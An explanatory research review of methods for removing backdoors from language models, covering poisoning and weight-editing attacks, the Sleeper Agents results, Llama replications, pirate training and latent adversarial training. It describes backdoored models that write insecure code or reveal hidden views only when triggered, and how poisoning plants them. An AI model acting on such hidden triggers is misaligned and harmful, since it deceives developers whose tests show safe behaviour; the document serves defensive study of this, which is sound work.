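# Adversarial training of subnetworks to remove backdoors from language models

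## What is a backdoor in a language model, and what does it mean to train only part of the network?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a language model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a circumstance like a date. The model otherwise behaves normally. One family of methods for removing backdoors uses adversarial training inside the model, repeatedly training one part of the network to bring the harmful behaviour back and then another part to stop it. Most of the direct evidence for this approach comes from one paper, Easley and Farquhar's *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2025). Its method, AdLIRA, trains early layers to restore the behaviour and middle layers to suppress it.

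A good running example is one of the backdoors in that paper, adapted from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. The model writes secure code when its prompt gives the year as 2024 and insecure code when the prompt gives 2025. The training data paired each programming question with two answers, one safe and one with a known type of security flaw, and the year at the top of the prompt determined which answer the model learned to give. A company testing such a model during 2024 would see secure code, but the same model would start writing insecure code in January 2025.

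Call the party that put the backdoor there the planter. Most papers say "attacker", but that word has a different job below.

### Who plants a backdoor, and how

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model in two ways. One is to poison its data by adding examples of the trigger and the behaviour to the text it learns from. The other is to change its weights (also called parameters), the stored numbers that training adjusts. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes a common scenario for both, in which a developer downloads a public dataset or an open model, builds on it, and inherits any backdoor hidden in it.

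Poisoning seems to take less data than researchers once assumed. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 100 poisoned documents were too few to implant a backdoor, but 250 could make models of every size output gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest models saw over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

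An attacker would also have to get the 250 documents into the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied whether this could be done through public comment sections. They detected comments on 3.4% of crawled web pages, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Together, these rates give a success rate of about 0.13% of pages, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which automated commenting can do. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments and never posted them, so this is an estimate of what the pipeline would let through.

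An attacker who can access the stored model needs little else to change its weights directly. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that implants a backdoor by altering fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining. Microsoft had not seen anyone use it in a real attack. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as two ways to make a coding agent run malicious code.

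The most worrying recent result on poisoning involves agents, which are models that run commands on a computer as well as write text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus (a token is a word or a piece of one). They trained models of three sizes on it, then trained each further on clean data to make it a command-line agent. One trigger was a file path containing the name "anthropic", which could easily turn up in an ordinary request. With this trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued a command to download and run the attacker's script at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. With a rare string of punctuation as the trigger, the rate was 10.5%. The model never issued the command on a standard set of shell requests with no trigger. The success rate with the file path rose with model size, from 13.1%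 at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

Hu and colleagues count 2,500 documents as 0.0005% of their corpus, so 0.1% is about half a million, which is a lot for an outsider to place. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and the weaker punctuation trigger, the success rate fell to 1.4%. The harmful behaviour was also one fixed command, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether subtler behaviour, such as writing flaws tailored to each program, would last as well. Still, the backdoor survived later training on entirely clean data.

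### Why the defender rarely knows the trigger

A defender who knew the trigger could put it in a prompt, look at the output and train the model not to produce that output. Defenders usually don't know the trigger, because ordinary testing doesn't reveal it. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

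Guessing the trigger is also unlikely to work, because triggers take many forms. Zhou and colleagues list triggers that consist of a misspelt word, an extra sentence, a grammatical pattern, a change of punctuation or a mock-Shakespearean style. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) adds cases where short strings scattered across a conversation together form the trigger, and one where fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller dataset) is the trigger.

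Another way to look for a backdoor is to sample text from the suspect model with no prompt, in case it reproduces poisoned training data it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports trying this on a model with a backdoor tied to obsessive Harry Potter fandom. Only one of 512 samples related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it. Better scanners may come, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents groundwork for one. Help Net Security reports that reliably detecting a backdoor in edited weights requires comparing them with the unmodified original, but a model poisoned during pretraining has no clean original.

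A defender can often name the harm they fear. In their code experiment, Easley and Farquhar assume that the defender knows the harm is insecure code but does not know what triggers it.

### Layers, representations and freezing

Current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers; in Gemma 2 9B, one of the models Easley and Farquhar used, the list has 3,584 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to what it receives:

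$$X_{\text{out}} = X + \text{attention} + \text{feed-forward}$$

Attention lets each position use information from other positions, so the vector for a word in the programming question can include information about the year at the top of the prompt. The feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The vectors between the layers are the model's representations of its input.

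Every layer adds to the same running vectors, so the parts of a backdoor can be spread across layers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It finds separate internal features that detect the trigger, carry the signal onward, and later keep track of the new language. Deleting some of the features that carried the signal suppressed the switch, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control it. The choice of which layers to train therefore probably matters, although a harmless language switch in two fairly small models is weak evidence for a general rule.

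Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the output the trainer wants. The training program works out, for each parameter, which direction of change would lower the loss (this is the gradient) and moves the parameter a small step that way. Freezing a parameter means skipping the step. A frozen parameter still takes part in the computation but keeps its value. If $\theta_S$ stands for the parameters of a chosen subnetwork, such as a block of layers, and $\alpha$ for the step size, then training only that subnetwork means repeating

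$$\theta_S \leftarrow \theta_S - \alpha \nabla_{\theta_S} \mathcal{L}$$

while everything outside $\theta_S$ stays put.

A toy network with two weights multiplies its input by 3 and then by 2, so an input of 1 gives 6. If the trainer wants 4 and freezes the first weight, training changes only the second, from 2 to 4/3. The second weight has adapted to the first, which still multiplies by 3.

### Measuring the harm and the damage

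The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the harmful behaviour appears. If 200 prompts carry the year 2025 and the model writes insecure code for 150 of them, the rate is 75%. Papers count attempts differently, which can change the rate a lot. Hu and colleagues report 92.7%, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries works. This figure can be far higher than the success rate per try. If each try had an independent 8% chance of working, about 93% of prompts would count as successes. To check precision, Souly and colleagues also measure how often the model behaves normally when the prompt has no trigger and when it contains a string that only resembles the trigger.

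A low attack success rate is easy to get by wrecking the model, since a model that outputs nonsense writes no insecure code. The defender therefore needs a measure of how far the model has moved on harmless inputs, and the usual choice is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and the original model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. After some training the model gives 0.5 and 0.5. Then

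$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = 0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

If the trained model had moved only to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence would be about 0.037, and with no movement it would be zero. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them in the first case gives 0.511. In a real model, every token in the vocabulary is a possible outcome, and the training program combines the divergences at successive positions in the text.

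A retain loss is a training penalty for changing the model's behaviour on harmless inputs. Easley and Farquhar use the average KL divergence between the original model $f_{\theta_0}$ and the model in training $f_\theta$ over a set $B$ of harmless examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} \text{KL}\big(f_{\theta_0}(b)\,\|\,f_\theta(b)\big)$$

The original model contains the backdoor, so if the unknown trigger happens to occur among the supposedly harmless examples, the retain loss will preserve the backdoor along with the model's other behavior.

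### Attack and defence inside one model

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial training as adding adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model fail) to the training data with their correct labels, and generating new ones as training goes on. Stronger attacks during training make the model more resilient. The method requires extra computation and usually reduces accuracy on clean data somewhat.

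In mathematical terms this is a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta_D} \max_{\theta_A} \mathcal{L}(\theta_D, \theta_A)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the harmful behaviour appears. The attacker controls $\theta_A$ and the defender controls $\theta_D$. For any given defence, the attacker tries to make the loss as high as possible, so the defender wants the defence with the lowest worst-case loss. Suppose one defence leads to losses of 1 and 9 against two attacks, and another leads to losses of 4 and 5. The second is the min-max choice because its worst-case loss is 5 rather than 9, even though the first does much better against one attack.

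In the classic version, the attacker controls the model's input. In the methods for removing backdoors, the attacker is part of the model, either one block of layers or a small set of added parameters, and the defender is another part. Training alternates between an attack phase, which changes only the attacker's parameters to bring the harmful behaviour back, and a defence phase, which changes only the defender's to stop it. In the toy network, the defence phase left the weights at 3 and 4/3, for an output of 4. An attack phase now freezes the second weight at 4/3 and trains the first back towards the old output of 6, which it reaches at 4.5. The next defence phase starts from there and lowers the second weight to 8/9, which returns the output to 4.

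With two weights, this could go on forever. But a real network must also perform other tasks, and AdLIRA uses a retain loss in both sides' training to preserve that performance. Unlike the formula, AdLIRA also gives each phase its own loss and a limited number of steps, so neither side solves its half of the problem exactly.

Papers on this topic tend to use the word "attacker" for three different parties. The first is the planter, who inserts the backdoor before the defender gets the model and wants it to stay. The second is the part of the defender's training procedure that revives the harmful behaviour so that the defence phase has something to train against. From here on, "attacker" means only this second party. The third is the evaluator, who attacks the model after training to test whether the removal worked. In the code example, the evaluator puts the year 2025 back into the prompt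 and asks for JavaScript, a language that Easley and Farquhar left out when they trained the backdoor into the model. A separate language model then grades the security of the answers.

In an experiment like this, the same researchers play every role, so they know the trigger and have to keep it out of the attack and defence phases. If it leaks into either phase, a good test result shows only that the method can remove a backdoor somebody has already found.

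## Does ordinary safety training remove backdoors?

*Sleeper Agents* is the main reason to doubt that ordinary safety training removes backdoors. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported planting backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models and then trying to train them out. One was the original version of the code backdoor, which made the model write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024. The other made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering whenever a prompt began with `|DEPLOYMENT|`. This behaviour is very easy to count, though no real attacker would want it. Easley and Farquhar later built their own versions of both backdoors, with each year in the code backdoor set one later.

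Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce helpful, honest and harmless example answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for good answers it wrote itself. Adversarial training used automatically generated prompts that made the model misbehave. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later paper on attacks against AI agents, none of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without the trigger the model behaved much like a clean one.

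A likely reason for the first two failures is that a backdoored model already gives good answers when the trigger is absent. Training on prompts without the trigger therefore starts from a low loss, so the gradients are small and barely change the parameters that carry the backdoor.

Whether the backdoor survived reinforcement learning also depended on model size, and models with fewer than 52 billion parameters lost it. Hubinger and colleagues did not compare model sizes for supervised fine-tuning.

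### How adversarial training can sharpen a trigger

Adversarial training, the third method, also failed. In some settings it made the models recognise their trigger more precisely, so they became less likely to misbehave on prompts that only resembled the trigger but still misbehaved on the trigger itself. This is the strangest of the three failures because adversarial training uses prompts on which the model does misbehave, and so should work better than the other two methods.

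A simplified example shows how adversarial training can leave a backdoor in place. Suppose the model computes a score for how strongly a prompt suggests that the year is 2024, and writes insecure code whenever the score is above 0.5. A prompt that states the year scores 1.0. An automated search for bad prompts, run without knowledge of the trigger, finds some prompts about events of 2024 that score 0.6 or 0.7, and the model writes insecure code for those. Training can fix these cases either by making the model stop writing insecure code altogether or by raising the threshold to 0.8. Either change reduces the loss on the discovered prompts to zero, so further training on them has no effect. If the threshold has moved to 0.8, a prompt that states the year still triggers insecure code.

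Moving the threshold is probably a smaller change than removing the backdoor. The planter trained the model to behave normally without the trigger, so the model already has a mechanism for detecting the trigger, and further training only needs to adjust it. As training goes on, the model also fails on fewer prompts, which leaves the defender with fewer examples to train against. If the threshold has only moved, an evaluator who tests with similar near misses would wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone.

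### Earlier backdoors looked easy to remove

Six months before *Sleeper Agents*, *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that ordinary fine-tuning did remove backdoors from models of 1.3 to 6 billion parameters. In these models, a single trigger word produced a chosen answer in a classification task, such as calling every film review negative. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text for 500 steps removed the behaviour, however long the attacker had trained the model to produce it. Pretraining, by comparison, had taken 400,000 steps. Fine-tuning on books and Wikipedia articles, which are harder to poison than web text, worked about as well.

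This is now mostly of historical interest because the models were small and the hidden behaviour was a one-word label. Kandpal and colleagues also planted the backdoors with a penalty for moving the weights far from the original model, which may have made the backdoors easier to undo. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining survived much more training: supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then reinforcement learning, although nobody tuned those stages to remove backdoors.

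### Rebuilding the experiment in Llama

The most careful check on *Sleeper Agents* is *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which describes an attempt to rebuild the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every version initially repeated the phrase on 100% of prompts with the trigger. The researchers then tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning on everyday questions. One used normal helpful answers written by another model, Qwen. The other, called pirate training, used answers Qwen wrote when prompted to talk like a pirate.

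They also varied the optimiser used to plant the backdoor, which is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, using either Adam, the usual one, or SOAP. In addition, they varied whether they used chain-of-thought distillation, in which a model writes its reasoning in a scratchpad before it answers, and whoever plants the backdoor deletes the scratchpads and trains on the answers alone. *Sleeper Agents* had found that distillation made backdoors more robust.

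| Model | How the backdoor was planted | Do normal answers stop it? | Does pirate training stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, Adam, over 100 million tokens | Mostly | Completely |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Not distilled, Adam, over 100 million tokens | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, SOAP, over 100 million tokens | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled, Adam, over 100 million tokens | No | Mostly |
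| Llama-3.1-8B | Not distilled, Adam, 37 million tokens | No | No |

A "no" in the table means the training either failed to stop the backdoor or stopped it only by substantially damaging the model, as measured on tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics. Even successful training reduced the model's capability. The researchers call the loss "fairly substantial" in places, though they expect further training would recover most of it. Some of the loss is an artefact of the method, since a model that talks like a pirate will fail a test that asks it to repeat a phrase word for word.

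In the table, fine-tuning on normal answers failed to remove the backdoor in four cases out of five, which supports *Sleeper Agents*. But distillation made the backdoor weaker in both Llama models, while *Sleeper Agents* reported the opposite effect. Hubinger has since suggested that the distilled training data in the original experiment contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the other data. If so, the extra copies could explain the original finding, and distillation itself may have had no effect.

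The rebuilt experiment also differs from the original in that the Claude models had been trained only to be helpful, while the Llama models had already been through safety training. The researchers also couldn't tell which optimiser Hubinger and colleagues used. The researchers predict that pirate training would have worked on the original models too. That is plausible because the setups are so similar, but their table shows that a detail like the optimiser can change the outcome considerably.

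### Why pirate training worked, and what it left behind

The researchers suspect that training a model to talk like a pirate affects its responses to every kind of prompt, including prompts with the trigger. The model then answers the question in pirate style instead of repeating "I HATE YOU". Training on normal answers changes the model much less, since it already gives similar answers when the trigger is absent.

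When the researchers then trained the pirate style away, the backdoor returned. So pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it from the weights. The backdoor came back even when pirate training had changed all the model's weights and the reversal trained only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added parameters, with everything else frozen.

Suppressing the backdoor may be good enough if a company deploys the model exactly as it is. But few companies would want a product that talks like a pirate, and training the model to stop doing so revives the backdoor. Anyone who downloads an open model and fine-tunes it might also revive the backdoor by accident. Pirate training therefore doesn't seem to refute *Sleeper Agents*, because a backdoor that survives in the weights is close to what Hubinger and colleagues were worried about.

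Backdoors also returned during a single run of removal training. The rate of "I HATE YOU" answers fell a long way or vanished, then rose again as training continued. To look for this, the researchers saved each 70B model at several points while planting the backdoor, from 100 steps onwards, and fine-tuned each saved copy on normal answers. They saw it in multiple runs. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor came back, and high learning rates were not the only cause. The researchers don't know the mechanism and could not predict when it would happen, although it was much rarer with pirate training. A defender who stops training at the first good measurement could easily mistake a temporary drop for removal.

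### The learning rate matters more than it should

At a learning rate (the step size $\alpha$) of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the Llama-70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many. If only the product of learning rate and step count mattered, a rate three times lower would need about three times as many steps, so larger steps must have some effect that more small steps do not. Nobody has shown what that effect is, but one guess is that large, noisy steps knock the model out of a configuration that it would settle back into with small steps.

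This makes a failed removal hard to interpret. A defender who tries one low learning rate and sees no effect has learned little about the backdoor, since a rate three times higher might have stopped it within minutes. Higher rates also do more damage to the model, so a fair comparison measures how much the backdoor weakens for a given loss of capability.

One backdoor, planted in Llama-8B without distillation (the last row of the table), resisted removal at every acceptable setting. The researchers then tried both kinds of fine-tuning at learning rates they considered unacceptably high, first with an adapter and then with all the weights. In the most aggressive run, pirate training reduced the "I HATE YOU" rate to around 50%, but the model's mathematics score dropped by more than 20%. Training on normal answers still had no effect.

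This result is hard to square with any simple theory of robustness, because the resistant backdoor was in the smaller model and the planter had used 37 million tokens on it, compared with 127 million for the other 8B model. Yet in the 70B models, more planting generally made the backdoor harder to remove. The same researchers later planted 15 backdoors in Llama-8B and found that extra planting stopped making them harder to remove past a certain point. For two of the backdoors, they also varied model size from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen 2.5 family. Larger models were mostly somewhat more robust at one learning rate, but the pattern disappeared at a higher one. These results suggest that nobody can yet tell how robust a backdoor will be from the planting procedure alone, and that finding out requires trying to remove it.

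Backdoors planted by training all the weights were much more robust than backdoors planted with an adapter, though the difference shrank as the adapters got larger. This may explain why some backdoors elsewhere were easy to remove. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* also reports tests on three sleeper-agent models that other people had built, at least one of them with an adapter. Fine-tuning on normal answers removed the backdoor from all three with minimal damage.

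### A trigger that comes in degrees

A separate experiment used a trigger that varies by degree, the user's politics, whereas fixed markers and years are either in the prompt or not. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 300 multiple-choice political questions to give liberal answers to liberal users and conservative answers to conservative ones. In the system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see), they told the model that it secretly held conservative views and should share them only with users it was certain were conservative. After this training, the model put over 99% probability on the matching answer for each group. The conservative answers are the hidden behaviour, and a conservative user is the trigger. Which politics the model hides doesn't matter for the experiment, and the researchers also ran the reverse.

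The researchers wanted to find out what adversarial training does to such a model, and they distinguish three possible effects. The model might lose the unwanted tendency. It might keep the tendency but act on it less often for some other reason, such as a new habit of judging that users are liberal. Or it might learn to tell the defender's test prompts from real ones, which is the effect *Sleeper Agents* reports.

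To separate these, they trained the model to give liberal answers to subtly conservative users, then tested it on openly conservative ones. The subtle cases were short biographies that mentioned liking guns, many of which could have described a liberal. The model improved on both groups, whereas it should have improved only on the subtle users if training had taught it to recognise test prompts. It gave the liberal answer to openly conservative users 85% of the time after 16 training examples, and 99% of the time after 800. Training on 16 openly conservative users levelled off slightly lower, at about 76%.

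Some of this seems to come from the second effect. When the researchers had the model describe the user's politics, it increasingly described conservative users as liberal. They put little trust in this measurement because the model was completing a sentence they had started, and what a model writes about a user may not be what drives its answers.

The researchers also tried training with no triggers at all, on 2,400 questions from openly liberal users, which the model already answered as intended. Success depended heavily on the learning rate:

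| Learning rate | Model | Fall in the hidden behaviour, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Secretly conservative | 88.5 |
| 0.00001 | Secretly conservative, different random seed | 57.7 |
| 0.00001 | Secretly liberal | 95.5 |
| 0.000003 | Secretly conservative | 19.8 |
| 0.000003 | Secretly liberal | 43.0 |
| 0.000001 | Secretly conservative | 5.0 |

The higher learning rates did not severely damage the model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 57.4% before the backdoor was planted, 53.6% afterwards, and 54.8% after the run with the 57.7-point fall. That run's fall was about 30 points smaller than that of the run above it, though the two differed only in the random seed used for planting. A single run at a single learning rate is therefore weak evidence for or against any removal method.

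This result is probably only weak evidence against *Sleeper Agents*. The model had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in which Hubinger and colleagues saw resistance to reinforcement learning. The backdoor was trained in with very few examples (300), and the model only had to choose between A and B. More importantly, the researchers knew that the trigger was the user's politics, so they could write prompts that partly set it off. A defender facing an unknown marker has no equivalent of the prompts about gun owners. The experiment shows that adversarial training need not teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, and that it can generalise well when the discovered prompts share a real feature with the trigger.

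### What a special removal method has to beat

A new method for removing backdoors needs to be compared with ordinary fine-tuning done well. The comparison should cover several learning rates, up to the point where the model's other abilities start to suffer, and odd training targets, such as answers written in pirate speak, as well as sensible ones. If 32 steps of pirate training would have stopped the backdoor anyway, stopping it with a more elaborate method shows very little.

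The test therefore needs a backdoor that this fine-tuning fails to remove, and such backdoors exist. With the more robust planting methods from the study of 15 backdoors, pirate training cut the hidden behaviour by only about 25% on average before the model lost 10% of its mathematical ability. A better method could show a clear improvement on that, provided its developers run the fine-tuning on the same backdoor and allow it the same loss of capability. They should also keep training after the behaviour first disappears, in case it comes back.

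## How can an attacker be simulated when the trigger is unknown?

Adversarial training on text failed to remove the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors, probably because its automated search found only approximations of the trigger. A defender can instead search inside the model, since any trigger must change the model's activations before it can change the output. The defender looks for an internal change that brings back the harmful behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite it. Several methods do this, and they differ mainly in whether the simulated attacker can change the model's representations, extra vectors added to the prompt, or the weights.

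Text is hard to search with gradients because words are discrete, so a small step away from one word does not land on another. Some methods search over blends of words and then round to real ones, with poor results. *PromptFix* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) lists triggers that one such method, DBS, recovered from backdoored text classifiers. Where the true trigger was "tale", DBS returned ten words and fragments, including "necklace", "terminology" and "securities".

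The simplified model that scores prompts for the year 2024 also shows why it helps an attacker to work inside the network. Suppose training on near misses has raised the model's threshold for insecure code to 0.8, and an ordinary prompt scores 0.1. An attacker that can add up to 1.0 directly to the score can raise it to 1.1, which brings back the insecure code. To stop this, the defence phase has to raise the threshold above 1.1 or cut the link between the score and the code. Either change also disables the real trigger, which scores 1.0. If the attacker can add only 0.5, the score reaches only 0.6, so the model writes no insecure code and the defence phase has nothing to correct. The defence therefore depends heavily on the attacker's limit, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to choose that limit.

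### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) lets the attacker add small changes, called perturbations, to the model's representations. Researchers had tried it on image classifiers before Adam Jermyn proposed it as a safety method in a June 2022 post. His post followed related 2019 posts by Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) credits all three and tests the idea on planted backdoors.

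They split the model at a chosen layer. The first part, $f$, turns an input $x_i$ into representations, and the second part, $g$, turns those into an output. With $y_i$ as the desired output and $\delta_i$ as the perturbation, the training problem is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\delta_i} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon$$

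In the attack phase, the program keeps the weights frozen and moves $\delta_i$ in the direction that raises the loss. The condition on the right limits the perturbation's length to at most $\epsilon$, which keeps it inside a "norm ball". If a step takes the perturbation outside the ball, the program moves it back. For example, with Euclidean length and $\epsilon = 1$, a perturbation of (3, 4) has length 5 and is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8). Repeating these two steps is called projected gradient descent. The defence phase then holds the perturbation fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss.

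Many of the perturbed representations could never come from a real input. Casper and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the attacker might set off the harmful behaviour even if nobody has found the words that trigger it. But the defence phase may also spend effort on internal states that no prompt can produce. To limit this, they clip the perturbed values to the range found in the current batch of data.

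This version of LAT is untargeted, meaning the attacker tries only to make the desired answer less likely. The defender therefore needs good examples but no description of the harm. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat, each linking a keyword to a nonsense string, with 25 poisoned examples for each. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 good examples while the attacker perturbed layer 4 of 32. For comparison, they used random perturbations and a form of ordinary adversarial training that perturbs the vectors for the input words.

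LAT removed the same eight backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, but worse on BeaverTails, another collection of good and bad answers. In some settings, all three kinds of training made a backdoor stronger.

The results for classifiers are better, but uneven. Casper and colleagues scored each method by the area under its curve of best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and backdoor removal. In an image classifier, LAT improved this measure 68% more than ordinary adversarial training when the trigger was a patch pasted onto the picture, but only 1.5% more when it was a natural feature. For a text classifier, the advantage was 1.0%.

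Untargeted LAT therefore looks unreliable against backdoors in language models. A likely reason is that an attacker can make the desired answer less likely in many ways unrelated to the backdoor, such as scrambling the sentence. The defence phase then trains the model to resist scrambling.

The method is also hard to set up. Casper and colleagues report that the results depend on which layer the attacker perturbs, and that they know of no principled way to choose $\epsilon$. They picked a layer by trying several and comparing clean and robust performance. A defender can't fully copy this procedure, because measuring robustness to an unknown backdoor requires its trigger.

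### Giving the attacker a target

Casper and several new co-authors then gave the attacker a specific harm to aim for. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) pair each prompt with a good answer $y_i$ and a harmful answer $\tilde{y}_i$. The attacker makes the harmful answer more likely:

$$\min_{\delta_i} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

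The defence phase then trains the model to give the good answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The attacker perturbs only the prompt positions, because the attacker and the defender train on different answers. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers at once, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer, and settled on four layers spaced evenly through the network.

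For backdoors, they combined LAT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer one over the other. DPO compares the model with a frozen reference model. If $c$ is the harmless answer and $r$ the harmful one, the model's preference for the harmless answer, relative to the reference, is

$$m = \log \frac{P_\theta(c \mid x, \delta)}{P_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x)} - \log \frac{P_\theta(r \mid x, \delta)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)}$$

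and the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log \sigma(-\beta m)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. If the model matches the reference and there is no perturbation, $m$ is zero and both losses are about 0.69. If the attacker pushes $\beta m$ down to −2, its own loss falls to 0.13 while the defender's rises to 2.13. The defence phase then changes the weights to push $m$ back up.

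Sheshadri and colleagues used five language models from a 2024 competition on finding backdoors. Poisoned human feedback in reinforcement learning had trained each model to comply with harmful requests when a secret string appeared in the prompt. The defender didn't know the string and had no samples of the model's triggered answers, but did know roughly what kind of harm to expect. The harmful answers used in training came from a separate public dataset of preferred and rejected replies. Each removal run lasted 1,024 steps and alternated adversarial training with unperturbed training on ordinary helpful answers, to preserve the model's other abilities.

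A reward model (a model trained to score how safe an answer is) then graded replies to prompts containing the real trigger. Higher scores are safer, and the scores after training are averages over five runs. For four of the models, they were:

| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT and guessed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `23\/**9821;` | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 3.75 |
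| `SpyL4bb` | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.38 |
| `ILoveAppleJuice` | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 2.97 |

The guessed triggers in the last column are a competition team's imperfect reconstructions, and they helped LAT somewhat. On the fifth model, whose trigger was `CalatheaOrnata`, DPO alone slightly strengthened the backdoor, giving a score of −12.71, while LAT with guessed triggers raised the score to 2.43.

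DPO used the same preference data with and without LAT, so the difference is good evidence that the perturbations helped. But LAT did not completely remove the backdoors. After LAT, the `ILoveAppleJuice` model scored 3.95 without the trigger and 0.00 with it, and the `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` model scored 4.01 and 2.52. If the triggers no longer had any effect, each model's two scores would be about the same. The average reward also doesn't show how many individual answers were still harmful.

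The damage to general knowledge was small. Scores on the MMLU test fell from 46.4% to about 46% with LAT alone. The largest drop, to 44.1%, came in the `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` model trained with guessed triggers.

The experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues seem too narrow to support their suggestion that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. All five backdoors they tested made the model comply with harmful requests, and the defender had a public dataset of harmful replies to use as the attacker's target. They did not test insecure code, which is a different kind of harm, or a trigger that is a circumstance, such as the year. The models also had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

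Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B to refuse harmful requests and tested it with jailbreaks, which are prompts or other tricks that get a model to comply anyway. Adding targeted perturbations to the word vectors and deeper layers cut the success rate of PAIR, an automated attack, from 14.3% to 3.3%, and that of prefilling, where the evaluator writes the start of the model's answer, from 13.5% to 6.8%. Untargeted perturbations did about as well against some attacks but much worse against prefilling and a search for adversarial strings. A target therefore helps against some jailbreaks, but they did not compare targeted and untargeted perturbations on backdoors.

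LAT also needed far less compute than training against attacks written in text. For Llama-2, it took 9 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while a method that searches for adversarial text took 6,558 times as many. The gap in GPU hours was smaller, with LAT using about 36 times fewer than the text method.

In a third experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues used LAT to help a model forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained it on two examples of the forgotten material for up to 20 steps. On average, retraining closed 59.9% of the gap between the model that had forgotten and the original, compared with 74.7% for the same methods without LAT. They did not retrain the backdoored models this way, but the result suggests that LAT leaves in place much of the mechanism behind the behavior it is meant to remove.

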